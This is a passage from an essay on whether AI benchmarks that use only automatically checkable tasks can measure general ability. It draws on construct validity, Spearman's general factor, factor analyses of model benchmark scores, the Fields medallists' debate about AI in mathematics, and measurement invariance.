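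Borsboom's objection to networks is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a real cause lies behind the scores, correlations will be among its effects, so a test that fails to produce them also fails by Borsboom's standard. Reynolds points out that Kane's method can be used without a theory of what reasoning is, because testers can still check whether each step from a score to a practical conclusion has support. The two approaches are compatible here, since the network gives "general ability" a meaning and the chain of inferences shows which claims about it a tester has justified.

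The network helps with the question of judged tasks because it turns a dispute about words into numerical predictions, but whoever draws it has to choose which relations to include. Freiesleben's illustration assumes that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence, whereas research on the MSCEIT found that emotional intelligence correlates substantially with other broad mental abilities. When the data and the network conflict, either could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but in this case the network seems more likely to be wrong.

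Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test the networks of relations between measures that they are supposed to rely on, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects AI researchers to find this testing easier, because they can run the same model on any number of tests, while people get tired. That is true of checkable tests, but validating a restricted measure depends on its links to judged tasks, which take far longer to score.

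### Whether ability causes the scores or consists of them

A doctor can take a patient's temperature in the mouth, ear or armpit. Body temperature causes all three readings, so a doctor who stops using the armpit is still measuring the same thing, though perhaps a little less accurately. A decathlon score, by contrast, is the total of an athlete's points from ten events. If the organisers drop the pole vault, they have a different contest, and a different athlete may win.

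General ability could be like either of these. On the causal model,

score on a task = (strength of link × general ability) + everything else that affects that task,

and on the composite model,

general ability = (weight 1 × score on task 1) + (weight 2 × score on task 2) + …

In the causal model, dropping a task removes one piece of evidence about general ability without changing the ability itself, whereas in the composite model it changes what "general ability" refers to.

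The two models differ on whether a tester can make up for the missing tasks by adding more checkable ones. Suppose the causal model is right and any two tasks correlate at 0.5, purely because general ability affects both. One task then correlates with general ability at 0.71, and the average of ten tasks at 0.95. These figures are the same whether or not the tasks are checkable, so the tester can replace every judged task with a checkable one without losing accuracy. On the composite model, extra programming problems cannot raise the correlation above the 0.87 in the earlier example, because that figure already assumes a perfect measure of the checkable half.

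Even under the causal model, a restricted test reliably measures general ability only if nothing else raises the checkable scores as a group. Training is an obvious way this could happen with AI, because developers can train a model on any task with an automatic reward. If that practice improves programming, mathematics and puzzle-solving together, the scores will correlate closely while the model gets no better at anything else. A test made only of checkable tasks would then measure general ability plus the effects of practice, and the tester would need judged tasks to separate the two.

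One theory can also combine the two models. *A Definition of AGI* bases its score out of 100 on the classification of abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Freiesleben describes this theory as building each ability from a weighted set of tasks, then explaining the correlations between abilities by a higher-level general factor. On this description, a tester who drops planning problems would change what "reasoning" means but might leave the general factor unchanged.

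### Which model people assume

Most definitions of AGI look like composites. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is a collection of jobs. Morris and colleagues' levels depend partly on the range of tasks a system can do. The score out of 100 is a sum. Majumdar found that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose the AGI label, which would make little sense if the label referred to a hidden cause. Even Legg and Hutter, who began with the idea of one ability to achieve goals, ended up with a weighted sum of rewards.

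Restricted tests make the most sense under the causal model. ARC Prize comes closest to assuming it. Solving its coloured-grid puzzles has no practical use, but the skill is worth testing if how efficiently a system learns the rule of a new puzzle also determines how well it learns everything else.

Problems arise when someone uses one model for the definition and the other for the test. A company could define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work, test its system only on programming, and claim that good programming reflects general intelligence. The definition doesn't support that claim, though it may be true. The company would have to show that its system's performance at programming and at other work has a common cause, and it can't show this without testing the other work.

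Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, doubt that there is a neutral way to pick the tasks. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because the word both describes behaviour and approves of it, as "healthy" does. A list of tasks for AGI therefore reflects a view about what is worth doing. They point out that Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their framework. Those tasks seem no harder to score than mental ones, so difficulty of measurement can't be the reason. They are also sceptical of the causal model of human intelligence, because statistical analysis of test scores can show that a common cause is possible without ruling out other explanations.

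If general ability is a composite of many abilities, the weight each one gets depends on values. No experiment could determine whether comforting the bereaved should count for 1 percent of the total or 10. Giving it no weight is also a value judgment, and a lack of agreement on how to score it doesn't justify that judgment. If general ability is instead an underlying cause of performance across tasks, values matter less, and the tester only has to find tasks that reveal it.

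Those tasks can include more than proofs and programs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The result is easy to check, even though making the money would require many decisions that nobody could grade one by one. Someone who accepts the causal model but wants to use only checkable results would learn more from tests like this than from another thousand proofs, provided the AI has to succeed more than once, since a single success could be luck.

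Most people who build AI tests don't say which model of capability they are using. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, observe that nearly all AI evaluations report an average over questions, which in effect defines capability as average performance on those questions. A growing minority use item response theory, in which a hidden ability determines the chance of answering each question correctly. Two AI models that both answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly have the same average, but under item response theory one can get a higher ability estimate if it got more of the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones.

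Bean and colleagues found such vagueness in many benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they were trying to measure. Among the definitions, 47.8 percent concerned something contested, with many possible definitions or no clear one. The reviewers classed 61.2 percent of the benchmarks as measuring something made up of several abilities and 36.5 percent as measuring a single whole. If a benchmark of the first kind omits one of those abilities, it measures only part of what it is meant to measure.

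Benchmarks often used questions because they were readily available. One in eight relied solely on this practice, called convenience sampling, and another 27.0 percent relied on it in part. (The paper's recommendations give 27.0 percent as the overall figure.) Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Cronbach and Meehl would probably have first asked how a benchmark's results compared with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, but only 35.2 percent made that comparison.

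Deciding whether a benchmark is valid also requires judgment. When two reviewers examined the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged .524, well below the minimums Caban proposes for AI evaluations. The percentages are therefore approximate, but correcting errors of that size would hardly show that the benchmarks were carefully built.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics has about as much agreement on scoring as any field, and AI scores extremely well in it. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. One was the construction of the first non-sofic group, which settled what Gowers, a Fields medallist, understood to be one of the most important open questions in group theory. According to *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026), OpenAI announced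 in September that an internal model had shown that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations and driven by an outside force can break down in finite time.

In an August post that he expected to date quickly, Gowers still doubted that AI was better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He argued that if it were, its speed would produce "much more of a flood of results". OpenAI's 722 papers arrived two months later, which removed that reason for doubt.

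A different doubt has lasted better. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao posted on the group's behalf in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

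They also explain why the proxy used to work. Nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign of them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it could go into a textbook. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the network for human mathematicians included a strong link between solving hard problems and understanding them. Nobody had tested that link on a machine, because no machine could solve the problems.

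The declaration covers both human and AI understanding of mathematics, but only the AI's understanding matters for measuring AI. The medallists mainly worry about whether people will go on understanding mathematics. People might not, even if AI understood everything and explained it superbly, because students who never struggle with a problem may not learn much. Gowers gives an example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, which formed a regular progression. The attempt got nowhere and would have scored zero, but years later Gowers understood difference sequences much better for having discovered them. This is a good reason to worry about mathematics education, but it isn't evidence of what AI can do.

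Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, finds that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions to people. Their proofs are often cryptic and full of needless calculation, even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. Human work goes through a similar stage, but mathematicians try not to leave it there. Cohn compares proofs left in this state to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if that proof is valid, it has had little of the influence a solution should have, because other mathematicians have not managed to understand it fully.

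If Cohn is right, these models would score very well on a mathematics test made of proofs, and the test would miss a large weakness in how they explain mathematics. Cohn is reporting an expert's impression and gives no measurements, but mathematicians could measure the weakness by comparing unlabelled explanations of the same theorem, much as the professionals did on GDPval. Developers may fix the weakness fairly soon. Its existence in September 2026 would still show that a model can be good at proving theorems and poor at explaining them, so a proof-only test is a risky measure of mathematical ability as a whole.

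M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians accepted output as a proxy for understanding when it applied to people. Departments count papers and citations, and hire young researchers based on their publication lists. Doğan agrees that understanding is the point, but thinks it strange to build institutions that reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

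Other mathematicians had made the same complaint about their field. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says the field had mistaken results for its real product long before AI models existed. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, ranks as the second-best result of a career a theorem that takes only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory to prove once the preliminaries are right. The achievement was largely in finding the right preliminaries, which nobody can check the way they check a proof.

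Doğan is right to point out the inconsistency, but that doesn't show that proofs are a good measure of mathematical ability in AI. A proxy can be valid for one group and not for another, and the medallists' explanation of why this one worked for people gives us reason to expect it to work less well for machines. Bessis's theorem suggests that it was never very good for people either. Universities could also correct for its flaws by asking a candidate's colleagues whether the papers contained any ideas. A restricted measure of AGI would count results but exclude opinions like these.

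Gowers's reason for refusing to sign is a harder problem for anyone who wants to add understanding to a test. Some mathematicians value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others value problems mainly because they lead to understanding. Gowers is closer to the first group, but he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both and doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

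For someone at the problem-solving end, an AI that solves problems without much understanding lacks nothing essential, so a proof-only test measures most of what counts. Someone at the other end sees solving problems as a means to understanding, which the test leaves out. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for solving problems and 40 for explaining them. A mathematician who gives solving four-fifths of the weight would put its ability at 84, while one who reverses the weights would put it at 51. They could agree on both scores and still disagree about how good the model is at mathematics. Dropping explanation doesn't avoid this dispute, because it gives solving all the weight, which is more extreme than either mathematician's weighting.

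Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response published by Proofs and Prompts. Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. This is a good reason not to test AI by whether one person can follow every line. But a test of explanation only requires mathematicians to agree that one explanation of a theorem is clearer than another, and they can do that even if they disagree about what understanding is.

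### Whether ability is a quantity at all

All this assumes that ability comes in amounts. Michell (2012) argues in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that it probably doesn't, and that psychologists have avoided the question since the first intelligence tests. Binet wrote that his scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, but arranged people in "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for Americans, underlined that phrase and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

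Michell answers by contrasting length with things that have an order but no equal steps. One metre added to ten metres is the same as one metre added to a hundred, so we can count metres. "Human", "primate" and "mammal" are in order from narrow to broad, but what separates humans from other primates is a different sort of thing from what separates primates from other mammals, so it makes no sense to ask which gap is bigger.

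Michell argues that levels of mathematical ability can be ranked but not measured in equal units. Suppose a test has an addition problem, an algebra problem and a geometry proof, in order of difficulty. Someone who moves from the first to the second has learned something different in kind from someone who moves from the second to the third. A person who can do all three is ahead of a person who can do only the first, but we can't say they are ahead by two equal units. The usual statistical models can fit the scores anyway, so a good fit is no evidence that the ability is a quantity. Michell would describe what the person knows and can do instead of reporting a score such as 20 out of 30.

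If Michell is right, the search for construct validity is a mistake, because there is no hidden quantity for the test to measure. The correlations above would also lose much of their meaning, and so would the statement that GPT-5 is 57 percent of the way to AGI. A defender of Borsboom's account could reply that Michell equates ability with the skills each question requires, when ability might be whatever lets someone acquire those skills. That is possible, but Michell puts the burden of proof on whoever says that such a quantity exists.

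Binet thought the objection made no practical difference, because people mostly use test scores just to rank others. But even a ranking of general ability is doubtful. If one system is better at proofs and another at comforting the bereaved, we can't rank them without deciding how much each task matters.

Michell's objection doesn't support a restricted measure. If we describe systems by what they can do, we should report the results as a list, much as Burnell and colleagues propose reporting each faculty separately. A tester could then write "not tested" beside research planning, and readers would see a gap that a total score hides.

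## Whether general ability is one factor, so that the excluded tasks would add little

A reader who sees research planning marked "not tested" may argue that a tester can infer the missing result from the others, if the systems that are best at programming and mathematics are also best at everything else. Human test scores follow this pattern to some extent, and psychologists have argued about why for more than a century.

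### The positive manifold and the general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at judging how shapes fit together and at repeating lists of digits. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different human abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50.

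Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, *g*, which represents general ability in the causal model. A test's loading is the strength of its link with *g*. If the other influences on different tests are unrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with reasoning and at 0.48 with memory, while reasoning and memory correlate at 0.42. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.6 for memory. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from *g*, so *g* accounts for 64, 49 and 36 percent of the variance in these tests, or about half on average. In real sets of human tests, the average is usually 35 to 50 percent, according to Gignac and Szodorai.

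Three tests provide little evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can be chosen to reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit. When it doesn't, researchers add more factors.

Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, factor analysis separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each. Principal component analysis skips this separation and finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most total variance, so its percentages are higher. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, a general factor accounts for 50 percent of the variance and the first principal component accounts for 60 percent. Even if the five tests were unrelated, the first component would account for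 at least 20 percent.

### Spearman's indifference of the indicator

Spearman argued in *The Abilities of Man* (1927) that any test measures a person's *g* as well as any other, provided that it correlates equally well with *g*. The subject of the test doesn't matter, and even "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" would do. This principle, which he called the "indifference of the indicator", favors restricted measures.

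I know of no better defence of leaving out judged tasks, because it concedes so much.

Supporters of excluding these tasks can argue that *g*, the general factor, affects research planning along with everything else, so a tester may as well measure it with proofs and programs, which are easier to score. Noisy scoring strengthens their case, because it lowers a test's correlation with *g*. They don't have to claim that choosing research projects lies outside general ability, or that everyone is equally good at it.

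Spearman had evidence for this from eleven tests that he and his colleagues gave to 114 children aged about 12 or 13. After they corrected the results for unreliability, the correlations with *g* were 0.89 for finding opposites, 0.74 for drawing inferences, 0.92 for judging whether statements were likely, and 0.79 for retelling a story. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a later study in which sets of tests built independently by different psychologists produced general factors that correlated above 0.95 with one another.

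Spearman also told stories about judges of intelligence, including one about an English schoolboy who did far better on the tests than his teachers expected. When the headmaster asked the staff, they agreed almost unanimously that the boy lacked intelligence. A week later the headmaster wrote again to say that the boy was found to be deaf and had been relying on lip-reading.

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence abstractly as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. For practical testing, they narrow this to novel standardised tasks with "veridical scoring", meaning objective criteria that people widely agree on. They apply the same wording to AI, so their practical definition comes about as close as Guttman's to excluding tasks without agreed scoring.

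This argument depends, however, on Spearman's proviso that someone must first measure how well a test correlates with *g*. Spearman admitted that the tests of his day had barely touched self-awareness or the understanding of other people. He found almost no evidence on the latter beyond one study, in which a test about social situations correlated with *g* at 0.67, compared with 0.94 for reasoning. The opposites test correlated at only 0.37 in that study, so a test's correlation with *g* can vary a great deal between studies.

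Practice can also make a good test a poor indicator of general ability. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them. Gignac and Szodorai describe a student who reached 68 after about 250 hours of practice, and 106 after another 350. Such training usually does little to improve other abilities, and in one experiment people who practised with digits didn't even improve with letters. Training an AI on checkable tasks could likewise make its scores on those tasks a poor indicator of its general ability.

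The theorem also gives no reason to prefer checkable tests. Spearman thought that teachers' estimates of intelligence would measure the same *g* if they drew on a broad enough range of observations. If he was right, a measure of general ability can leave out judged tasks without harm, or include them if the judging is good.

### Other explanations of the same correlations

A general factor in the scores doesn't prove that a general ability causes it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, which summarises the correlations between scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes those correlations. Several theories include psychometric *g* but not psychological *g*.

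Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small mental elements. If there are thousands of independent elements and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will share about half their elements and correlate at about 0.5, although no element is general. On this theory, a judged task correlates with programming only as far as it uses the same elements. Writing a research plan might use many of those elements, while comforting a widow might use few.

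Mutualism, which van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, holds that abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another develop. A child who reads well, for example, learns more words, which makes reading easier still. If an ability that has to be judged is linked to the tested ones in this way, it will improve along with them. For an AI model, the equivalent would be that training on programs also improves its advice.

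Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed process overlap theory, which holds that different tests use some of the same mental processes, such as keeping several facts in mind, and that weakness in one such process limits performance on many tests. A system that can't keep many facts in mind will plan research badly, but being able to do so doesn't guarantee good judgment about which projects are worth pursuing.

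None of these theories entitles a tester to assume that an untested task goes with the tested ones.

AI benchmark scores could rise together for a reason that has no close human parallel, which is that developers work on many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world, in which developers improve all the abilities because customers want them all. It contrasts this with a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but tasks that developers neglect would keep up only in the deep one. If Wei and Karpathy are right that judged tasks are harder to train on, developers are likely to neglect them.

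### Factor studies of AI models

Researchers apply factor analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In an early 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. They thought it reflected achievement, or acquired knowledge, more than intelligence.

Later studies also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor explaining 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 percent, though up to three components were larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's first component explained only about half, and its second was borderline. The models that scored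 high on the second component were Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at acting as agents and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which benchmarks they include. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that a 2023 study by Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

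The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models a study includes. Later models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations even between skills that have little to do with each other. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

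Krakauer analyzed 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with 58 percent of the scores missing. All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on five central benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance, and for 77 percent after Krakauer subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date.

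Krakauer also split the models by period and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the following months, and 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the decline to specialisation, as some laboratories began building models that reason at length before answering.

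The last figure is very weak evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period to destroy any real relationship, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64 percent or more. With four models, shuffled scores would give a share that high more often. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

Krakauer's claim that models trade one skill for another also has a problem. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. That would make the average correlation about −0.25 whether or not models trade skills. The differences between pairs may still be meaningful, since competition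 mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming problems.

Kearns (2025) suspects in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. Larger models trained on more data get better at a wide range of tasks, whereas no such variable dominates human test scores. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which determine the scores apart from measurement error. The statistical model fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than ordinary factor analysis did, by measures that reward simplicity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach that ignores measurement error.

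This matters when comparing similar systems. Suppose that checkable skill and judged skill each correlate with size at 0.8 and have nothing else in common. Across models of all sizes, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which looks like fairly good evidence of a shared ability. Among models of the same size, they won't correlate at all, so a programming score would not help predict which of two equally large models has better judgement.

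Some researchers prefer a profile of abilities to a single factor. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in April. The researchers rated tasks on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning they demand and how unusual they are. They derived a model's profile from its results on many rated tasks and used it to predict whether the model would succeed at new tasks. They also found that existing benchmarks often test abilities they weren't designed to test.

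This is a more careful way to predict results on untested tasks than relying on a general factor. A tester could rate the demands of research planning, compare them with a system's profile and predict how well the system would do, but would still need judges to check the prediction.

### What the studies say about judged tasks

Most of these studies can't show how judged tasks relate to the general factor, because their benchmarks consist almost entirely of checkable tasks. Krakauer's five central benchmarks are multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with known answers, and short programs with tests. A strong factor among them shows that scores on checkable tasks correlate with each other. The human evidence has much the same gap, since Gignac and Szodorai say that all valid intelligence tests use veridical scoring. Research on emotional intelligence offers a little evidence, since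 it suggests that scores in a subject without an obvious answer key can still correlate with scores in other subjects.

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, partly fill the gap for AI. They tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks from six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and mathematics, stories, figurative language and humour. AI judges scored 24 of the sets, and formulas scored most of the others. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance across the six areas. They also analysed the AI-judged and formula-scored sets separately and found a single factor in each, which accounted for 85.5 percent of the variance in the AI-judged sets and 73.6 percent in the formula-scored ones.

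Models with higher overall creativity scores also tended to do better on more conventional tests. The creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with Artificial Analysis's general index and 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge, but only 0.53 with an index of mathematics. These correlations are a rough guide to how performance on judged tasks relates to performance on checkable ones, because the creativity score includes both kinds of task.

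Estimates of how closely creative ability is tied to general capability may also be too high, because AI judges may exaggerate the advantage of stronger models. Beaty and colleagues checked their methods on 718 short stories by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a five-point scale, human raters gave GPT-4's stories an average of 2.94 and GPT-3's 2.85, a gap of only 0.09. An AI judge gave them 3.92 and 2.95, a gap of 0.97. Beaty and colleagues trained their own judge, which showed a gap of 0.60.

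The models' rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. Beaty and colleagues gave 80 of the models five further tasks that people had also done, and scored the answers for novelty and diversity. The rankings on the two sets of tasks correlated at 0.56. Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th to 3rd, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. Scores on the five tasks correlated more strongly with one another among models than among people, so correlations found in people may be a poor guide to AI.

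Estimates for creative writing alone vary just as much. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares several writing benchmarks with MMLU-Pro. The correlation is 0.87 for a ranking based on users' votes, but 0.47 for a test of how well a model incorporates required characters, objects and motives into a short story. Neither test provides much evidence about a model's ability to choose research projects.

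### Correlation and level

Even a perfect correlation between scores on checkable and judged tasks wouldn't show that a system is good at judged tasks. Suppose five systems score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on checkable tasks and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on judged ones, and a skilled human would score 50 on both. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. A tester who looked only at the checkable scores would conclude that all five systems had reached human level, but three of them score below the human on judged tasks.

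A tester who knows about the 30-point deficit can easily correct for it. But finding the deficit requires scoring some judged tasks, and a new training method could change it. Factor analysis cannot show whether real systems have such a deficit.

Gignac and Szodorai argue that a general factor doesn't imply a high level of ability, since researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. They therefore object to defining AGI as human-level AI and would instead use the term for the variance that AI systems' scores have in common. AGI in that sense could exist among quite weak systems. But people who ask whether a new model is AGI usually want to know what it can do.

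*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes reporting a model's uneven abilities by expressing each score as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the average of expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. The "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's distances from the human average, fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

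The newer model improved on both tasks, and such improvements produce a positive correlation across models. But the older model was excellent at one task and below average at the other. Both tasks are checkable, so even a measure restricted to checkable tasks can hide large differences among them if it reports only an average.

A factor analysis can also miss a weakness that every system shares, which might matter more than all the differences between the systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for six systems from Google and OpenAI. The systems were strongest in knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. If all systems were equally bad at planning, their planning scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with any other scores.

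### When a noisy judged score improves the ranking

For someone who only wants to rank systems, levels don't matter, and the cost of exclusion depends mostly on one number. Call the true correlation between checkable and judged ability *r*, and define overall ability as the mean of the two, each with a variance of 1. The covariance between the checkable part and the mean is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, and the variance of the mean is also (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

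correlation of the checkable part with overall ability = √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

At *r* = 0.5 the correlation is 0.87, as in the earlier example. As *r* approaches 1, so does the correlation, and Spearman's theorem holds almost exactly.

Suppose the tester adds a judged score with a reliability of 0.5, puts both scores on the same scale and gives them equal weight. The third column of the table shows how well the combined score correlates with overall ability. The last column shows the correlation if the tester instead chooses the best weights.

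| True correlation *r* | Checkable score alone | With judged score, equal weights | With judged score, best weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

If the two scores are weighted equally, adding the judged score helps when *r* is below about 0.65 and does harm when *r* is higher. At *r* = 0.9, the checkable score already contains nearly all the useful information about judged ability, so including the judged score adds mostly noise.

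With the best weights, adding the judged score can't make the combined score worse than the checkable score alone, because the tester could always give the judged score a weight of zero. At *r* = 0.9 it should get about an eighth of the weight of the checkable score, and at *r* = 0.3 a little over half. A high *r* is therefore a reason to give judged tasks little weight, but it never quite justifies ignoring them unless grading costs too much. However, the tester has to know *r* and the reliability to choose the weights, and bad estimates could make the combined score worse than the checkable score alone.

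If the weights must be equal, the point at which the judged score stops helping depends on its reliability *R*:

crossover value of *r* = 1 − (1 − *R*) ÷ (2 × √*R*)

The crossover is 0.03 for a single reviewer at the least reliable Norwegian funder (*R* = 0.18), so adding that reviewer's score would almost never help. It is 0.81 for three GDPval graders grading the same piece of work (*R* of about 0.68).

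The reliability of a model's average over many tasks can be higher still. The chance error in a model's overall GDPval score was at most about 3.5 percentage points. If the true scores of the models being compared had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability would be 100 ÷ (100 + 3.5²) = 0.89 and the crossover 0.94. Noise is therefore a poor reason to exclude judged tasks when a tester can use many of them, unless *r* is extremely high.

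The two figures for creative writing, 0.47 and 0.87, would imply correlations of 0.86 and 0.97 between a perfect checkable score and overall ability. If other judged tasks are similar, a restricted test would usually rank systems in roughly the right order, though it would make more mistakes between systems of similar ability. But a few creative writing benchmarks are weak evidence about judged tasks in general.

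### How to measure the correlation

A study that measured *r* properly would need many models, a broad set of checkable tests, and several kinds of judged tasks, such as research plans, business strategies and personal advice. The judged tasks would need to vary because *r* could be high for stories and low for research plans.

The judges should be people with relevant experience, since AI judges may exaggerate the advantage of strong models. They should not know which model produced each piece of work, and several of them should score each piece so that the researchers can estimate reliability and correct the correlation for noise. The researchers should also report *r* among models of similar size and age, because a correlation across all models may mostly reflect that newer and larger models are better at everything.

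Epoch AI suggests telling the deep world from the contingent one by finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained on and checking whether it correlates with general capability. Unfamiliar judged tasks would suit this test well. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so developers would have to help, or researchers would have to write new tasks and keep them secret.

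The number of models limits the precision of the correlation estimate. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.65 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.85, which covers nearly every position in this debate. With 60 models, the interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.78. The real uncertainty would be larger, because models from the same company resemble each other and the correction for noise adds error.

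Such a study would be expensive but possible. Each of GDPval's comparisons took an hour or slightly more. At an hour per grading, having three people grade each of 60 models on 50 tasks would take 9,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Adding unlabelled work by human professionals would cost little more and would show how good the models are at judged tasks, as well as how they rank.

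## Whether the same score means the same for machines and people

Comparing AI systems with professionals on judged tasks takes thousands of hours, so people usually infer the result from test scores. If a system matches a very good engineer's scores in programming and mathematics, they expect it to work like a very good engineer. Employers have seen how people with such scores turn out, so this is a fair expectation of a human, but it is an assumption about an AI. It can be checked with methods that psychologists developed to find out whether a test score means the same thing for different groups of people.

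### What psychologists mean by test bias

A test is biased if the same score means different things in different groups. A difference in average scores is not bias. A tape measure gives higher readings for basketball players than for jockeys because the players are taller. Similarly, if AI systems average 90 on a test and people average 60, the systems may be better at what the test measures.

One standard for this is measurement invariance. A test has it if test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of getting each score, whatever group they belong to. In a simple version,

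score on a question = starting level + (loading × ability) + noise.

If the loading differs between groups, the question is a better sign of ability in one group than in the other. If only the starting level differs, the question is easier for one group at every level of ability. Testers can then still rank members within each group, but they can't compare members of different groups. Saying that an AI has reached human level requires that kind of comparison.

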